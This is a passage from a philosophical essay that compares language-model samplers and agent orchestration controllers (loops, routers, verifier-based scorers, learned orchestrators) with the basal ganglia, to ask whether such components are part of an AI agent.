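A greedy sampler would have looked up the order every time, so the model would never have learned that escalating works better here. During this kind of training, the sampler's randomness supplies variation for the model to learn from, as LMAN's does for a young finch.

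Correcting this point has little effect on Keshet's main argument. The score comes from outside the model, and Keshet could say that a model trained on it still doesn't understand why one answer is better. But the correction makes it harder to dismiss a sampler's randomness as noise.

After training ends, the sampler keeps drawing tokens, but the model usually no longer learns from them. The sampler's role in training is then little reason to count it as part of the deployed agent, unless a past role is enough. The case for counting LMAN as part of the agent is stronger in an adult male finch. Damage to LMAN has few short-term effects on his song, but an intact LMAN still varies the song, and he still adjusts that variation when a female is listening.

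## Orchestration controllers compared with the basal ganglia

Orchestration controllers deal with larger units than tokens, such as commands, answers and finished pieces of code. Some compare several options before anything takes effect, so they seem to fit premise 4 (that the software does the same job as the basal ganglia) better than samplers do. But engineers use the word "controller" for programs that do very different things, some of which hardly select at all.

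### What controllers select

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, which use language models to find and fix software faults. Seven of them mainly use a **plain loop**, which runs each command the model outputs and adds the result to the history until the model signals that it has finished or a budget runs out. The simplest of the 13, mini-swe-agent, gives the model one tool, a command line, and crashes if the history grows too long for the model. In such a loop, the network and sampler have already selected the command when the controller receives it, so the controller decides little except whether to continue.

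Other controllers follow **fixed priority rules**. Google's Gemini CLI uses seven layers of rules to decide which model should handle a request. It checks the layers in a set order and uses the first decision it reaches. As in Brooks's robots, the order of the layers determines the outcome, regardless of how strong the support for a different outcome is in a lower layer.

Some rules apply to a single proposed action. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, a second model rates the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100, and the controller blocks any call that scores above 80. The controller holds an action back, as the basal ganglia do in the selection theory, but here no other action is competing with it.

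A **router** sends each request to one of several models or tools. Routers can be very simple. The one in the agent OpenHands checks only whether the request includes an image and whether it fits within a model's token limit.

A **scorer** compares candidates that already exist. At least five of Rombaut's 13 agents do this in some form. Agentless generates 20 patches (proposed code changes) by default and selects one by majority vote. SWE-agent can make several complete attempts at a task and have a reviewer model pick the best. Prometheus asks a model up to ten times which patch is best, but stops once the leading patch's margin exceeds the number of votes left. If the first six votes agree, for example, the other four cannot change the result. Stopping early therefore saves computation without changing which patch wins. The rule resembles an animal waiting for enough evidence before it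 acts, except that in the basal ganglia model a lower threshold can change which action wins.

Finally, a **learned orchestrator** is a model trained to divide a task into parts and choose which other models or tools work on each part.

### Routers and orchestrators that learn

Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a router that learns something like salience. Fugu is a language model with a small added layer that takes the network's internal state as input and produces one logit for each worker model it can call. The faster of its two versions sends the request to a single worker without first writing any text.

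To train this version, the developers ran every worker several times on problems with known answers and averaged each worker's rewards. The softmax function then turned these averages into target probabilities. If three workers average 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the temperature is 0.3, dividing by the temperature gives 3, 2 and 1, which softmax converts to targets of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Fugu learned to predict such targets from the problem alone. An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted Fugu on longer coding tasks, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 for failing.

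Fugu resembles the basal ganglia in that it selects among options by their strength, while other components supply the content of those options. But Fugu selects a worker before any of the workers has proposed anything. Fugu's logits reflect how well each worker is likely to do, so it selects which model to query, and that model's proposal goes ahead without competing against others.

Learned orchestrators have more freedom. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained the Conductor, a model with 7 billion parameters, to coordinate seven workers, most of them much larger. The Conductor writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step names a worker, gives it an instruction and lists the earlier answers it may read. For one programming problem, the Conductor had one worker devise an algorithm and another turn it into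 code. In some plans, several workers attempt a problem independently and then debate their answers.

The researchers used reinforcement learning on 960 problems. The Conductor wrote a group of plans for each problem, and each plan earned 0 if the software could not read it, 0.5 if it led to a wrong answer and 1 if it led to the right one. The training method compares each plan's reward r with the rest of its group:

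A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If four plans earn 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.41, so A is 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. Training makes the first two plans more likely and the other two less likely. Like the dopamine signal in the striatum, A depends on whether a result was better or worse than expected, and here the expectation comes from the other plans for the same problem.

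The Conductor averaged 77.3 per cent across seven benchmarks, compared with 74.8 per cent for GPT-5, its best worker. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 87.5 per cent, against 84.8 for the best single worker.

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) used the same method to train a model with 8 billion parameters. The reward also depended on cost, speed and the user's tool preferences, but a failed attempt received no reward. The orchestrator scored 37.1 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many fields, compared with 35.1 per cent for GPT-5, and was 2.5 times as efficient.

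Su and colleagues also gave the job to models without such training. GPT-5 passed most of the work to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5 regardless of cost. A model that solves problems well can evidently still be bad at choosing which model should solve them.

These orchestrators meet Redgrave and colleagues' requirement that experience should change a selector's priorities, at least until training ends. However, the Conductor writes its workers' instructions, so it helps create the proposals. In this respect these orchestrators are less like the basal ganglia than Fugu is, because in the selection theory the basal ganglia only release proposals.

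### Choosing between four patches

Suppose a program crashes whenever a user leaves a date blank. A coding agent's model writes four candidate patches. A second model, the verifier, reads them and estimates how likely each one is to be correct. The controller then submits the patch with the highest estimate.

| Patch | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Hides the error message | 0.22 |
| B | Checks for a blank date on entry | 0.81 |
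| C | Checks for a blank date just before using it | 0.78 |
| D | Rewrites all the code that handles dates | 0.47 |

Researchers use arrangements like this as a standard baseline. In *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026), for example, a verifier picks the best of three finished patches in one set-up and the best of three possible actions at each step in another.

The selector needs a common scale, which the verifier provides if a score means the same thing for a small patch as for a large one. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* avoids separate scores because general-purpose models are poorly calibrated for assigning them. Its selector instead reads the whole list of candidates and returns the number of the best one, without assigning a salience to any of them.

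The controller selects one patch outright even when its lead is slight. It submits all of patch B and none of C, although B is only 0.03 ahead. The 2001 model of the basal ganglia, without its loop through the cortex, released two actions only partly when they were this close.

Patches A, C and D never reach the program, so they do not interfere with patch B. A controller that merged B and C might insert the same check twice, much as the Khepera robot mixed two movements when two gates were partly open.

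**Persistence** matters only if the controller selects more than once. When it selects an action at every step, small fluctuations in the scores could make an agent alternate between two ways of fixing the same fault. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* reports that, with two equally strong options and noisy inputs, a rule that always took the maximum switched 500 times in 1,000 steps, while a basal ganglia model switched twice. A coding agent's history gives it some protection, because once it has edited a file in one way, the model's next candidates will usually build on that edit.

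Experience does not change the controller's rule of always taking the highest score. The verifier may have learned from earlier patches, but developers normally finish training it before the agent starts work.

The basal ganglia can also hold back every action, an ability ordinary samplers lack. If patch A were the best of four bad patches, this controller would submit it and hide the error message. An engineer could prevent this by requiring a minimum score.

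So the scorer does well on the checklist, but two steps in the example could each count as the selector. If the verifier corresponds to whatever determines salience in the brain, the counterpart of the basal ganglia is the line of code that finds the largest of four numbers, as a greedy sampler does with logits. If the verifier is also part of the selector, the selector reads the patches and judges their merits, which is much more than the basal ganglia do according to the selection theory.

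Most of the benefit seems to come from judging the candidates. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* tested two agents on 89 command-line tasks. With eight candidates at each turn, the smaller agent's success rate rose from 47.5 to 55.2 per cent. The larger agent's rose from 73.3 to 77.9 per cent with four candidates, but was slightly lower with eight than with four. Both agents needed about 40 per cent fewer turns with four candidates and about 50 per cent fewer with eight. But the selectors were more capable than the models whose actions they picked, and could have completed most of the tasks themselves, so some of the improvement may come from their better knowledge of how to do the tasks.

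A scorer counts as a selector only if its choice depends on something about the candidates, so generating several candidates is not enough. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot that carries out whichever of two candidate movements has the higher predicted chance of success. As a control, the researchers pick one at random. Both candidates come from the same source, so the random pick gives each possible movement the same probability as generating only one candidate.

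If a plain loop had the same fault to fix, the model would write one patch and the loop would submit it. With only one patch, there would be no scale for comparison and no winner or losers. Any persistence would come from the model and its history, and nothing in the loop would learn. A bad patch would go through unless the engineers had added a check like the one in Codex CLI. Such a check would give the loop a threshold, which the scorer in the example lacks, but not the scorer's competition between patches.

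The table compares all five kinds of controller. Fugu stands for routers and the Conductor for learned orchestrators.

| | Plain loop | Fixed rules | Router | Scorer | Learned orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares existing proposals | No | Sometimes | No | Yes | Usually not |
| Common scale | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not explicit |
| Decisive win for a slight lead | No contest | Rank decides | Yes, if it takes the top score | Yes | Depends on sampling |
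| No interference from losers | No losers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Persistence | Left to the model | Only if a rule provides it | May learn it | Left to the history | Within a plan |
| Priorities change with experience | No | No | During training | Only if the verifier learns | During training |
| Can hold everything back | With an added check | If a rule does so | No | With a minimum score | No |

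Premise 4 is false for plain loops. It is closest to true for scorers, if the job of the basal ganglia is to settle competitions between existing proposals. Routers and learned orchestrators match this description poorly, but they match another theory of the basal ganglia better.

### Models and robots with a basal ganglia selector

Stocco, Lebiere and Anderson (2010), in *Conditional Routing of Information to the Cortex*, proposed that the basal ganglia direct information between areas of the cortex. In their model, the basal ganglia select each signal's source and destination areas separately. They relate the model to production systems, programs made of if-then rules that psychologists have long used to simulate human thought. For example, a rule might send what a person has just seen to the area that prepares a response.

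*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes an orchestrator's task in nearly the same terms. At each call, the orchestrator selects a worker and a set of earlier outputs for that worker to read. The outputs are the sources and the worker is the destination. With seven workers and three earlier outputs, the orchestrator has 7 × 2³ = 56 possible calls. The Conductor makes the same two selections when it names a worker and lists the answers that worker may read.

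If Stocco and colleagues are right, premise 4 is more plausible for orchestrators than the selection theory suggests. Their simulations performed simple tasks, developed automatic responses with practice and reproduced some impairments of Parkinson's and Huntington's diseases. Routing could therefore explain these findings, although other accounts explain some of them too. The comparison with the Conductor is also incomplete, because routing a signal does not require writing new instructions to go with it.

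Engineers can now add a basal ganglia selector to a model as a ready-made component. The documentation for Nengo, a software platform for simulating neurons, includes an example with three actions called eating, sleeping and playing. One action has a salience of 0.8 and the others 0.1, and the action with the highest salience changes every second. The selector switches to the new action after a short delay.

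*A Spiking Neural Architecture for Coordinating Arm and Locomotor Control* (Steffen, DeWolf et al., 2026) presents a simulated humanoid robot with such a selector. The selector receives one signal for the usefulness of walking and another for the usefulness of drawing, and releases either the leg controller or the arm controller. The robot could walk along a path and then switch to drawing a figure eight. The paper describes the selector and both controllers as a single integrated architecture.

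The selector in *The value of information and the emergence of communication* worked less well with the rest of its robot. Two small simulated robots had to find a patch of food and stay on it. In each robot, three systems competed for control of the wheels: a program for exploring, a program for avoiding obstacles, and a neural network developed through simulated evolution. The network also produced a bid for control, which contributed to its salience.

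Robots with the selector spent 36 per cent of their time on the food, compared with 59 per cent for robots controlled by the network alone. The built-in programs interrupted the network's search, and the avoidance program treated the other robot as an obstacle when the two should have been feeding side by side. Evolution could also adjust the selector's priorities, and in all three runs it made the robots less inclined to avoid obstacles. The study did not test a selector choosing among several learned proposals, which would be closer to the vertebrate brain.

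All these builders count the selector as part of the model or robot. Stocco and colleagues do so because they are modelling the brain, which includes the basal ganglia, so their model relies on premise 2 and cannot independently support it. The robots' designers were free to decide what to include.

A second robot study shows that this decision establishes little. *Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation* (Montes-Gonzalez, 2026) describes robots in which a neural network selects one of five actions, but fixed rules can replace its selection. The rules make a robot that has reached the food signal to its partner 90 per cent of the time, whatever the network has selected. If a robot is stuck, the rules make it signal or explore with a probability that is initially 0.20, starts to rise at the ninth consecutive decision, and can reach 0.95.

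These rules don't compare the strength of competing proposals, and evolution cannot change them. Montes-Gonzalez acknowledges that they are not a model of the basal ganglia, but still describes each agent as incorporating them. The same researcher's other robot study includes a detailed basal ganglia model in the robot in the same way. If builders include both kinds of mechanism, including one is not evidence that it does the job of the basal ganglia, or that it is part of the agent because it does this job.

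The way a selector develops is better evidence. In the robots with a basal ganglia model, the selector's 17 adjustable settings could evolve along with the network's connections. A successful robot passed on both, so the two succeeded or failed together, roughly as an animal's organs do. The fixed rules in the second study did not evolve this way. Most orchestrators don't develop together with their workers either, because developers usually train the orchestrator and leave the workers unchanged.

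### Employers and traffic lights

One objection is that a controller is outside the agent it controls. A traffic light affects when a driver moves but isn't part of the driver, and an employer who picks one of several reports is also outside, like the architect's client.

The traffic light seems most like a plain loop or a set of fixed rules, because it works the same way wherever drivers are going. But this cannot be why it is not part of the driver, since in the selection theory the basal ganglia also work only from salience.

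A better explanation is that a traffic light, like the prompts from Mr. M's wife, works only if someone notices it and responds. Some controllers also work this way. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) describes seven if-then rules that detect unproductive patterns, such as planning, exploring and then planning again without acting, and add a written correction to the model's next prompt. The agent's success rate was 6.2 percentage points higher with the rules, but Deng compared tasks from before and after their introduction, so differences between the tasks may explain some of the increase.

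Deng compares these rules to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement. If the agent is the model alone, the rules are more like Mr. M's wife, because they act by giving the model something to read. If the agent includes the scaffold, the correction passes between two parts of the agent, as a signal might pass between two areas of a brain. A scorer avoids this ambiguity because it determines which action runs without needing the model to respond to a correction.

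The comparison with an employer suits scorers and learned orchestrators better. The Conductor is not part of GPT-5, just as a manager is not part of an employee. But the conclusion of the argument from precedent is that controllers are part of the AI agent, which includes more than one model, as a manager is part of a firm. The comparison therefore supports the objection only if the system as a whole is not an agent, and it gives no reason to think that it isn't.

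A controller that selects at every step also has a closer relationship with the model than an employer has with an employee. When the verifier in *Agent-Editing World Model* picks one of three actions, only that action and the reasoning behind it enter the agent's history. The model therefore starts its next turn with no record of the rejected actions, whereas an employee remembers writing a rejected report. The entry for the selected action also works like an efference copy, since it indicates to the model which proposal went ahead.

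The selector in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* reads the history before picking an action, so the agent's past actions also affect what it selects. Its selections change how the agent behaves, even in attempts that fail. On a set of hard tasks, a third of the larger agent's failed attempts involved repeatedly running a command that did not work, and the selector reduced this to a tenth. The selector therefore passes the two-way test for being part of the mechanism that produces the agent's actions.

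These are good reasons to count such a controller as part of the agent, particularly if it has also learned from the results of the agent's actions. But they depend heavily on the controller reading and judging the proposals, and in the selection theory the basal ganglia do neither. The case for the controllers with the strongest claim to be part of an agent therefore depends more on features the basal ganglia lack than on the precedent.

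Three descriptions of learned orchestrators all put the orchestrator inside the agent but differ over the workers, the models it calls. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains only the orchestrator and treats the workers as part of the environment. Su and colleagues call their orchestrator the "brain" of the agent and describe the other models as tools. Sakana AI presents Fugu and its workers to the user as a single model. If the workers are outside the agent, the orchestrator differs from the basal ganglia, which select among proposals from the rest of the same brain.

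## Where the comparison with brains breaks down

Even a sampler or controller that did exactly the job of the basal ganglia would be connected to its system differently than the basal ganglia are to the rest of the brain. Engineers can replace it quickly, one copy can serve thousands of conversations, and a user or operator may configure it. It was often not trained together with the network, and nothing in the system maintains or repairs it.

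A difference like this counts against treating a selection mechanism as part of an agent only if it would also exclude a part of the brain that had the same feature. It should also not exclude the network, because that would leave the agent with hardly any parts.

### Swapping a part

An engineer can replace a random sampler with a greedy one by changing a single setting, without retraining the network. No one can do this to a rat's basal ganglia. Because the sampler is so easy to replace, it may seem more like a tool that the agent uses than a part of the agent.

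If being easy to swap put a selection mechanism outside the agent, it would put the network outside too, because the network is just as easy to swap. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers can move most applications from Claude Fable 5.1 to the newer model by changing little more than the model's name. A conversation that began on the older model can continue on the newer one and keep its earlier reasoning.

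Researchers can also replace parts of the basal ganglia, though not instantly. Rats with damage to the striatum on both sides become hyperactive, which *Neuronal Replacement as a Tool for Basal Ganglia Circuitry Repair* attributes to a loss of inhibition that transplanted cells can restore. In *hESC-derived striatal progenitors grafted into a Huntington's disease rat model*, rats without a graft fell off a rotating rod sooner and sooner over six months, while rats given cells derived from human stem cells did not get worse. In mice, *Better Outcomes with Intranigral versus Intrastriatal Cell Transplantation* found that transplanted dopamine neurons and the animals' own neurons formed connections with each other. Once such cells work inside the animal, it would be odd not to count them as part of it.

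Suppose surgeons replace a woman's basal ganglia with an electronic implant. It receives the same signals from her cortex, sends the same signals to her thalamus and brainstem, and learns from dopamine as her own nuclei did. She behaves as before. Like the newer brain stimulators, the implant is not part of her organism, but it passes the two-way test for being part of the mechanism behind her actions. One night, a technician swaps it for an exact copy, and she wakes up with the same habits and preferences. If being easy to swap excluded the implant from the mechanism, a permanently wired implant could be part of it while a plug-in one could not, even though the two work identically.

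If a sampler were built permanently into the chip that runs the network, the agent would behave exactly as before, because the circuit would receive the same logits and pick the same tokens as the old code. If the sampler was not part of the agent before, it is hard to see how building it into the chip could make it so. The chip's power regulator is just as permanent, but it plays no role in choosing tokens. Permanence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being part of an agent, and the ease of swapping a sampler is an incidental engineering detail.

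However, the ease of swapping samplers indicates that very little of what distinguishes one AI agent from another is in its sampler. A standard sampler contains nothing learned, so a new one works at once. The woman's spare implant, by contrast, had to contain a copy of everything her first one had learned, because with a blank one she would have lost many of her habits.

### Sharing a part

One running copy of a sampler can pick tokens for thousands of conversations, whereas a rat's basal ganglia serve one rat. If each conversation has its own agent, the sampler looks like a shared service, such as a city's water supply.

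The conversations share the network in the same way. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) describes the language model as stateless because it works only from its current input. Whatever makes an agent the same agent over time has to come from material such as its prompts, memory and retrieved documents. A shared thing can also be part of more than one individual, as a liver is when conjoined twins share it.

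Sharing matters more for some controllers than for others. Suppose a router sends one customer's request to a weaker model because other customers are waiting. The router is selecting between conversations to suit the service as a whole, which is a good reason to place it outside each customer's agent. That reason doesn't apply to a program that scores four patches for one fault and picks one, because the patches it may score for other faults don't affect its choice.

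Two samplers can also share one network. In the refund dispute, a greedy sampler looks up the order, while a random one that draws 0.70 escalates the case. If the network alone is the agent, it either made two incompatible decisions at once or left the decision to something outside itself. It seems more natural to count two agents, each consisting of the network and one sampler, and each making one decision.

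This example is weaker support for counting samplers as part of the agent than it seems, because running a single random sampler twice could also produce both decisions. Perrier and Bennett's formal model of an agent's state includes the context, memory, retrieved documents and policy settings but no sampler, so both runs begin in the same state in their model. The example shows that the network alone does not determine what the agent does. It does not show that whatever does determine it is part of the agent, since the shopper's coin determined her choice without being part of her.

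Two samplers should also disagree less often when the context contains decisive information. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) had models pick from six responses, such as choosing option A, vetoing or deferring. In the strictest test, one model gave the expected response 99.8 per cent of the time. When Jia removed only the information that determined the response, the figure fell to 3.7 per cent. If the context determines an action this firmly, changing the sampler is unlikely to change the action much. Jia does not claim that these results make the models agents or show that they work like brains.

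### Setting a part from outside

A developer can raise a sampler's temperature, and many services have let users do it too. One could object that the sampler belongs to whoever sets it.

Some leading companies no longer let users change the sampler's settings. According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Opus 5, requests with a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k fail. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5 models*, reproduces an error message in which a GPT-5 model accepts only a temperature of 1. Removing users' access did not make the sampler more a part of the agent. The company still sets it, but the company also trains the network, and users still influence the network through their prompts. Outside influence therefore doesn't distinguish the sampler from the network. It doesn't exclude parts of a brain either, since KD's basal ganglia were still his when doctors adjusted them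 with ropinirole.

Outside control is another feature that samplers have only because of how they happen to be engineered, since a network can also set its own sampler. *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* (2024) describes an added module that uses the network's internal state to choose a temperature from a fixed list. *The End of Manual Decoding* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes small added components that predict both a temperature and a value of p for every token. When a prompt asked for output with low diversity, the predicted temperature fell by 0.11 on average and p by 0.06. The user's request then affected the sampler through the network, much as a finch's song varies less when a female is listening.

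Controllers are harder to classify if an operator stays in control while the agent works. An operator who sets a minimum score in advance has helped to design the controller, but one who approves or rejects each action is a selector outside the agent, like the architect's client. In that case, the program only passes on the operator's decision.

### Learning together

An animal's cortex and basal ganglia develop together, and rewards keep adjusting the connections between them. But programmers write most samplers without any particular network in mind, and developers usually train an orchestrator while leaving its workers unchanged. This difference deserves more weight because a shared history helps explain why an animal's parts suit one another.

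Samplers do have some shared history with networks, because reinforcement learning uses sampled text. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, went further and trained a network and its temperature control together. At each token, a small added component receives the network's internal state and determines whether to change the temperature. If so, it draws a number z between 0 and 1 and sets the temperature to

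T = T_min + z(T_max − T_min).

If the limits were 0.5 and 1.5, for example, z = 0.3 would give a temperature of 0.8.

Training alternated between updating the network and updating the temperature control, and rewarded both for correct answers. The system learned to use higher temperatures for uncertain steps in its reasoning and lower ones for calculations and final answers. Across six mathematics benchmarks, a model with 4 billion parameters averaged 40.9 per cent with learned temperatures and 39.6 per cent with the best fixed temperature. The gain is small, but it came from a sampler setting trained on the same rewards as the network.

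Most training systems keep the two further apart. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) notes that many of them generate text with a separate, less precise copy of the model, which prevents the usual training signal from passing back through the sampling step. It proposes learning from the temperature at which each finished text would have been most likely. In the refund example, escalating has a probability of 0.09 at temperature 0.5, 0.20 at 1 and 0.25 at 2, so training would favour higher temperatures if escalating turned out well. Wang, Ma and colleagues froze a finished network and trained only the added components, for 400 steps.

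Transplants suggest that a part can acquire a shared history after it joins. *Enriched Environment and Exercise Enhance Stem Cell Therapy* describes rats that learned a choice task before researchers damaged the striatum, so the striatal grafts that some of them later received had no part in the original training. After 30 days of retraining, only the rats with grafts did well again. *Differentiation of pluripotent stem cells into striatal projection neurons* cites evidence that the grafted tissue is needed for new learning, not only for carrying out the response.

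On its first day, the woman's implant had no shared history with her cortex, yet it already did everything her own nuclei had done. It arguably inherited her history, because its connections copied hers, but even a real shared history is not enough to make one thing part of another. Tennis partners can train together for years and adapt to each other's game without becoming part of each other.

Shared training is better treated as evidence that two components work as one mechanism. Components that have adapted to each other under the same rewards are more likely to do so than components that were recently combined. The lack of shared training is therefore a weak reason against counting an ordinary sampler, or an orchestrator trained separately from its workers, as part of an agent.

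### Maintenance and repair

A rat's body supplies its basal ganglia with energy, removes their waste and replaces their worn-out molecules. The basal ganglia in turn help the rat find food. Nothing in a language agent maintains its sampler or controller in this way. Engineers correct the code, and technicians replace the machines it runs on.

No change of wiring would remove this difference. A coding agent that fixed a fault in its own controller would come closer to self-repair, but it would still depend on people for electricity and hardware.

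However, the network does not maintain itself either, so the sampler's lack of self-maintenance is no reason to exclude it from an agent that includes the network. The woman's implant also relies on a battery and a technician, yet it helps to produce her actions. The lack of self-repair shows that an AI agent is not an organism. If only organisms could be agents, there would be no AI agent for a sampler or a controller to be part of. That is an objection to the conclusion of the whole argument rather than to the inclusion of any one component.

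### Gates inside the network

The comparison could also fail because the closest counterpart of the basal ganglia is inside the network. Anyone who counts the network as part of the agent needs no precedent for counting its internal selectors. The basal ganglia would then give little support for counting the sampler and the controller, which would need a separate argument.

Many current language models contain a selector of this kind. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several small networks, called experts, and a learned router that scores the experts for each token. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the router keeps the top two. Softmax assigns them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer adds their outputs using those weights. The other two experts do not run. The router uses a common scale, learns from experience and develops together with the experts it selects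 among, so it meets several of Redgrave and colleagues' requirements that a sampler leaves to other components. Like Fugu, though, it selects experts before they have produced any output.

Seol (2026) objects in *The Giant Hippocampus* that the experts all have the same structure, whereas brain areas differ. Seol compares the transformer, the design behind most language models, to the hippocampus, and recommends adding a separate gate inspired by the basal ganglia. But the objection is mainly about the experts. In the selection theory, a selector chooses among competitors only by their salience, so whether they are built alike doesn't matter to the selector.

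Attention, the central operation of a transformer, also works as a learned gate. For each token, the network calculates a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. The query represents what the token needs from earlier text, the keys represent what each earlier token offers, and the values are the content to pass on. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) gives the standard formula:

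Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

Here Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. If a token's query matches three keys with scaled scores of 3, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The token receives mostly the first value, with a little of the other two. So an attention gate lets losing options partly through, as happened in the robot with high simulated dopamine, while a sampler blocks them completely.

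### A transformer on a test of human memory

Some neuroscientists think the basal ganglia also control gates in working memory. An input gate determines what the prefrontal cortex stores, and an output gate determines which stored item it uses. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory* (Traylor, Merullo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a transformer would develop such gates without anyone building them in.

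The model's task is adapted from one designed for people. The model tracks two registers, each holding one symbol. Each item names a register, shows a symbol and includes an instruction to store or ignore it. The model reports whether the symbol matches the one already in that register. If register 0 holds symbol 5 and the next item is "ignore, register 0, symbol 4", the answer is "different", and register 0 still holds symbol 5.

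The model had only two layers with two attention heads each, and it reached 100 per cent accuracy. In the second layer, items marked "store" received 86.8 per cent of the attention and items marked "ignore" received 0.4 per cent. When the researchers changed only the keys of a stored item, as if it had been marked "ignore", attention moved away from the item every time, so the keys worked as an input gate. Changing the register in the query made the model read from the other register, so the queries worked as an output gate.

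Not every transformer finds this solution. The researchers trained 20 more models from different random starting points. Five were perfect, and the rest scored between 94 and 99.99 per cent. Several of the imperfect models failed the tests for gating, with scores as low as 49 per cent, so they may have solved most of the task in another way. *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024) studied a task in which the model has to recall an item from a fixed number of steps earlier. It found that attention is essential for doing the task well but also limits how much the model can keep track of. Both studies show that attention can learn to gate memory, but they used very small transformers, so they provide much less evidence about large language models. Gating a memory is also different from selecting an action, although the two are connected when a model's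 actions depend on what it has just read.

### Changing a belief and changing an action

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, studied competing answers in models with 27 and 70 billion parameters. For example, they might tell a model that the capital of France is New York and then ask it for the capital. Internal representations of both Paris and New York, which the researchers call beliefs, can appear while the model reasons. They repeatedly added back an internal state that encoded the belief the model had not selected as it continued reasoning.

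The final preference shifted towards the strengthened belief in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the task, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. A shift counted as a success even if it did not change the answer. For example, if the intervention changed the logits from 6 for Paris and 4 for New York to 5.5 and 4.5, the case would count even though Paris was still ahead.

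The experiment is good evidence that representations inside the network affect which action wins. It doesn't show where the selector is, because strengthening a proposal would have the same effect wherever the competition takes place. In the selection theory, too, salience arises outside the basal ganglia.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, came closer to locating it. Their agent, which used a 20-billion-parameter model, moved through a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, writing out its reasoning before each move. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a direction, which showed the move it preferred at that point.

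The preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. The probability of the eventual move averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the text and 0.92 in the last quarter, so the move was usually almost decided before the sampler drew it.

Okcu and colleagues then changed the reasoning text by giving the model the map from one decision with part of its reasoning from another. The move that matched the borrowed reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the model's original move on that map. Adding a single sentence in favour of the second-ranked move often changed the model's preference. It did so in every case where the probability of the eventual move was below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases where that probability was at least 0.95.

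Editing the network's internal state worked much less well. Pushing the state over the last 12 tokens of reasoning in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same as pushing it in a random direction. Replacing the whole state over those tokens with one from another decision redirected 20.8 per cent of moves. Other edits, or edits in other places, might have worked better.

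These results don't contradict those of Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who intervened throughout the reasoning and counted any shift in the intended direction. Because their models kept writing after the intervention began, some of its effect may have passed through the new text.

In Okcu and colleagues' agent, then, selection seems to be spread over the network and the text it writes, with no single component making the choice. This resembles the view that an animal's choices emerge from a loop through the cortex and basal ganglia. The sampler also does more than make the final draw, because it picked every token of the reasoning that shifted the preference. But it shares that role with the network, and it does not itself resolve the competition between moves.

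### Which differences count

| Difference from the basal ganglia | Against samplers | Against controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can swap it | No | No |
| Many conversations share it | No | Only if it selects between conversations |
| People set it from outside | No | Only if a person selects each action |
| It did not learn with the network | Weakly | Weakly, if developers trained it separately |
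| Nothing in the system repairs it | No | No |
| The network may already have selected | Yes, as a counterpart of the basal ganglia | Yes for plain loops, much less for scorers |

The last difference affects samplers most. It makes them weak candidates for the counterpart of the basal ganglia, though it does not exclude them from the agent. The same applies to a plain loop. A program that scores several finished patches is a stronger candidate. Each patch comes from a separate run of the network, and no single run has compared them, so the competition between them is still unresolved when the program receives them.
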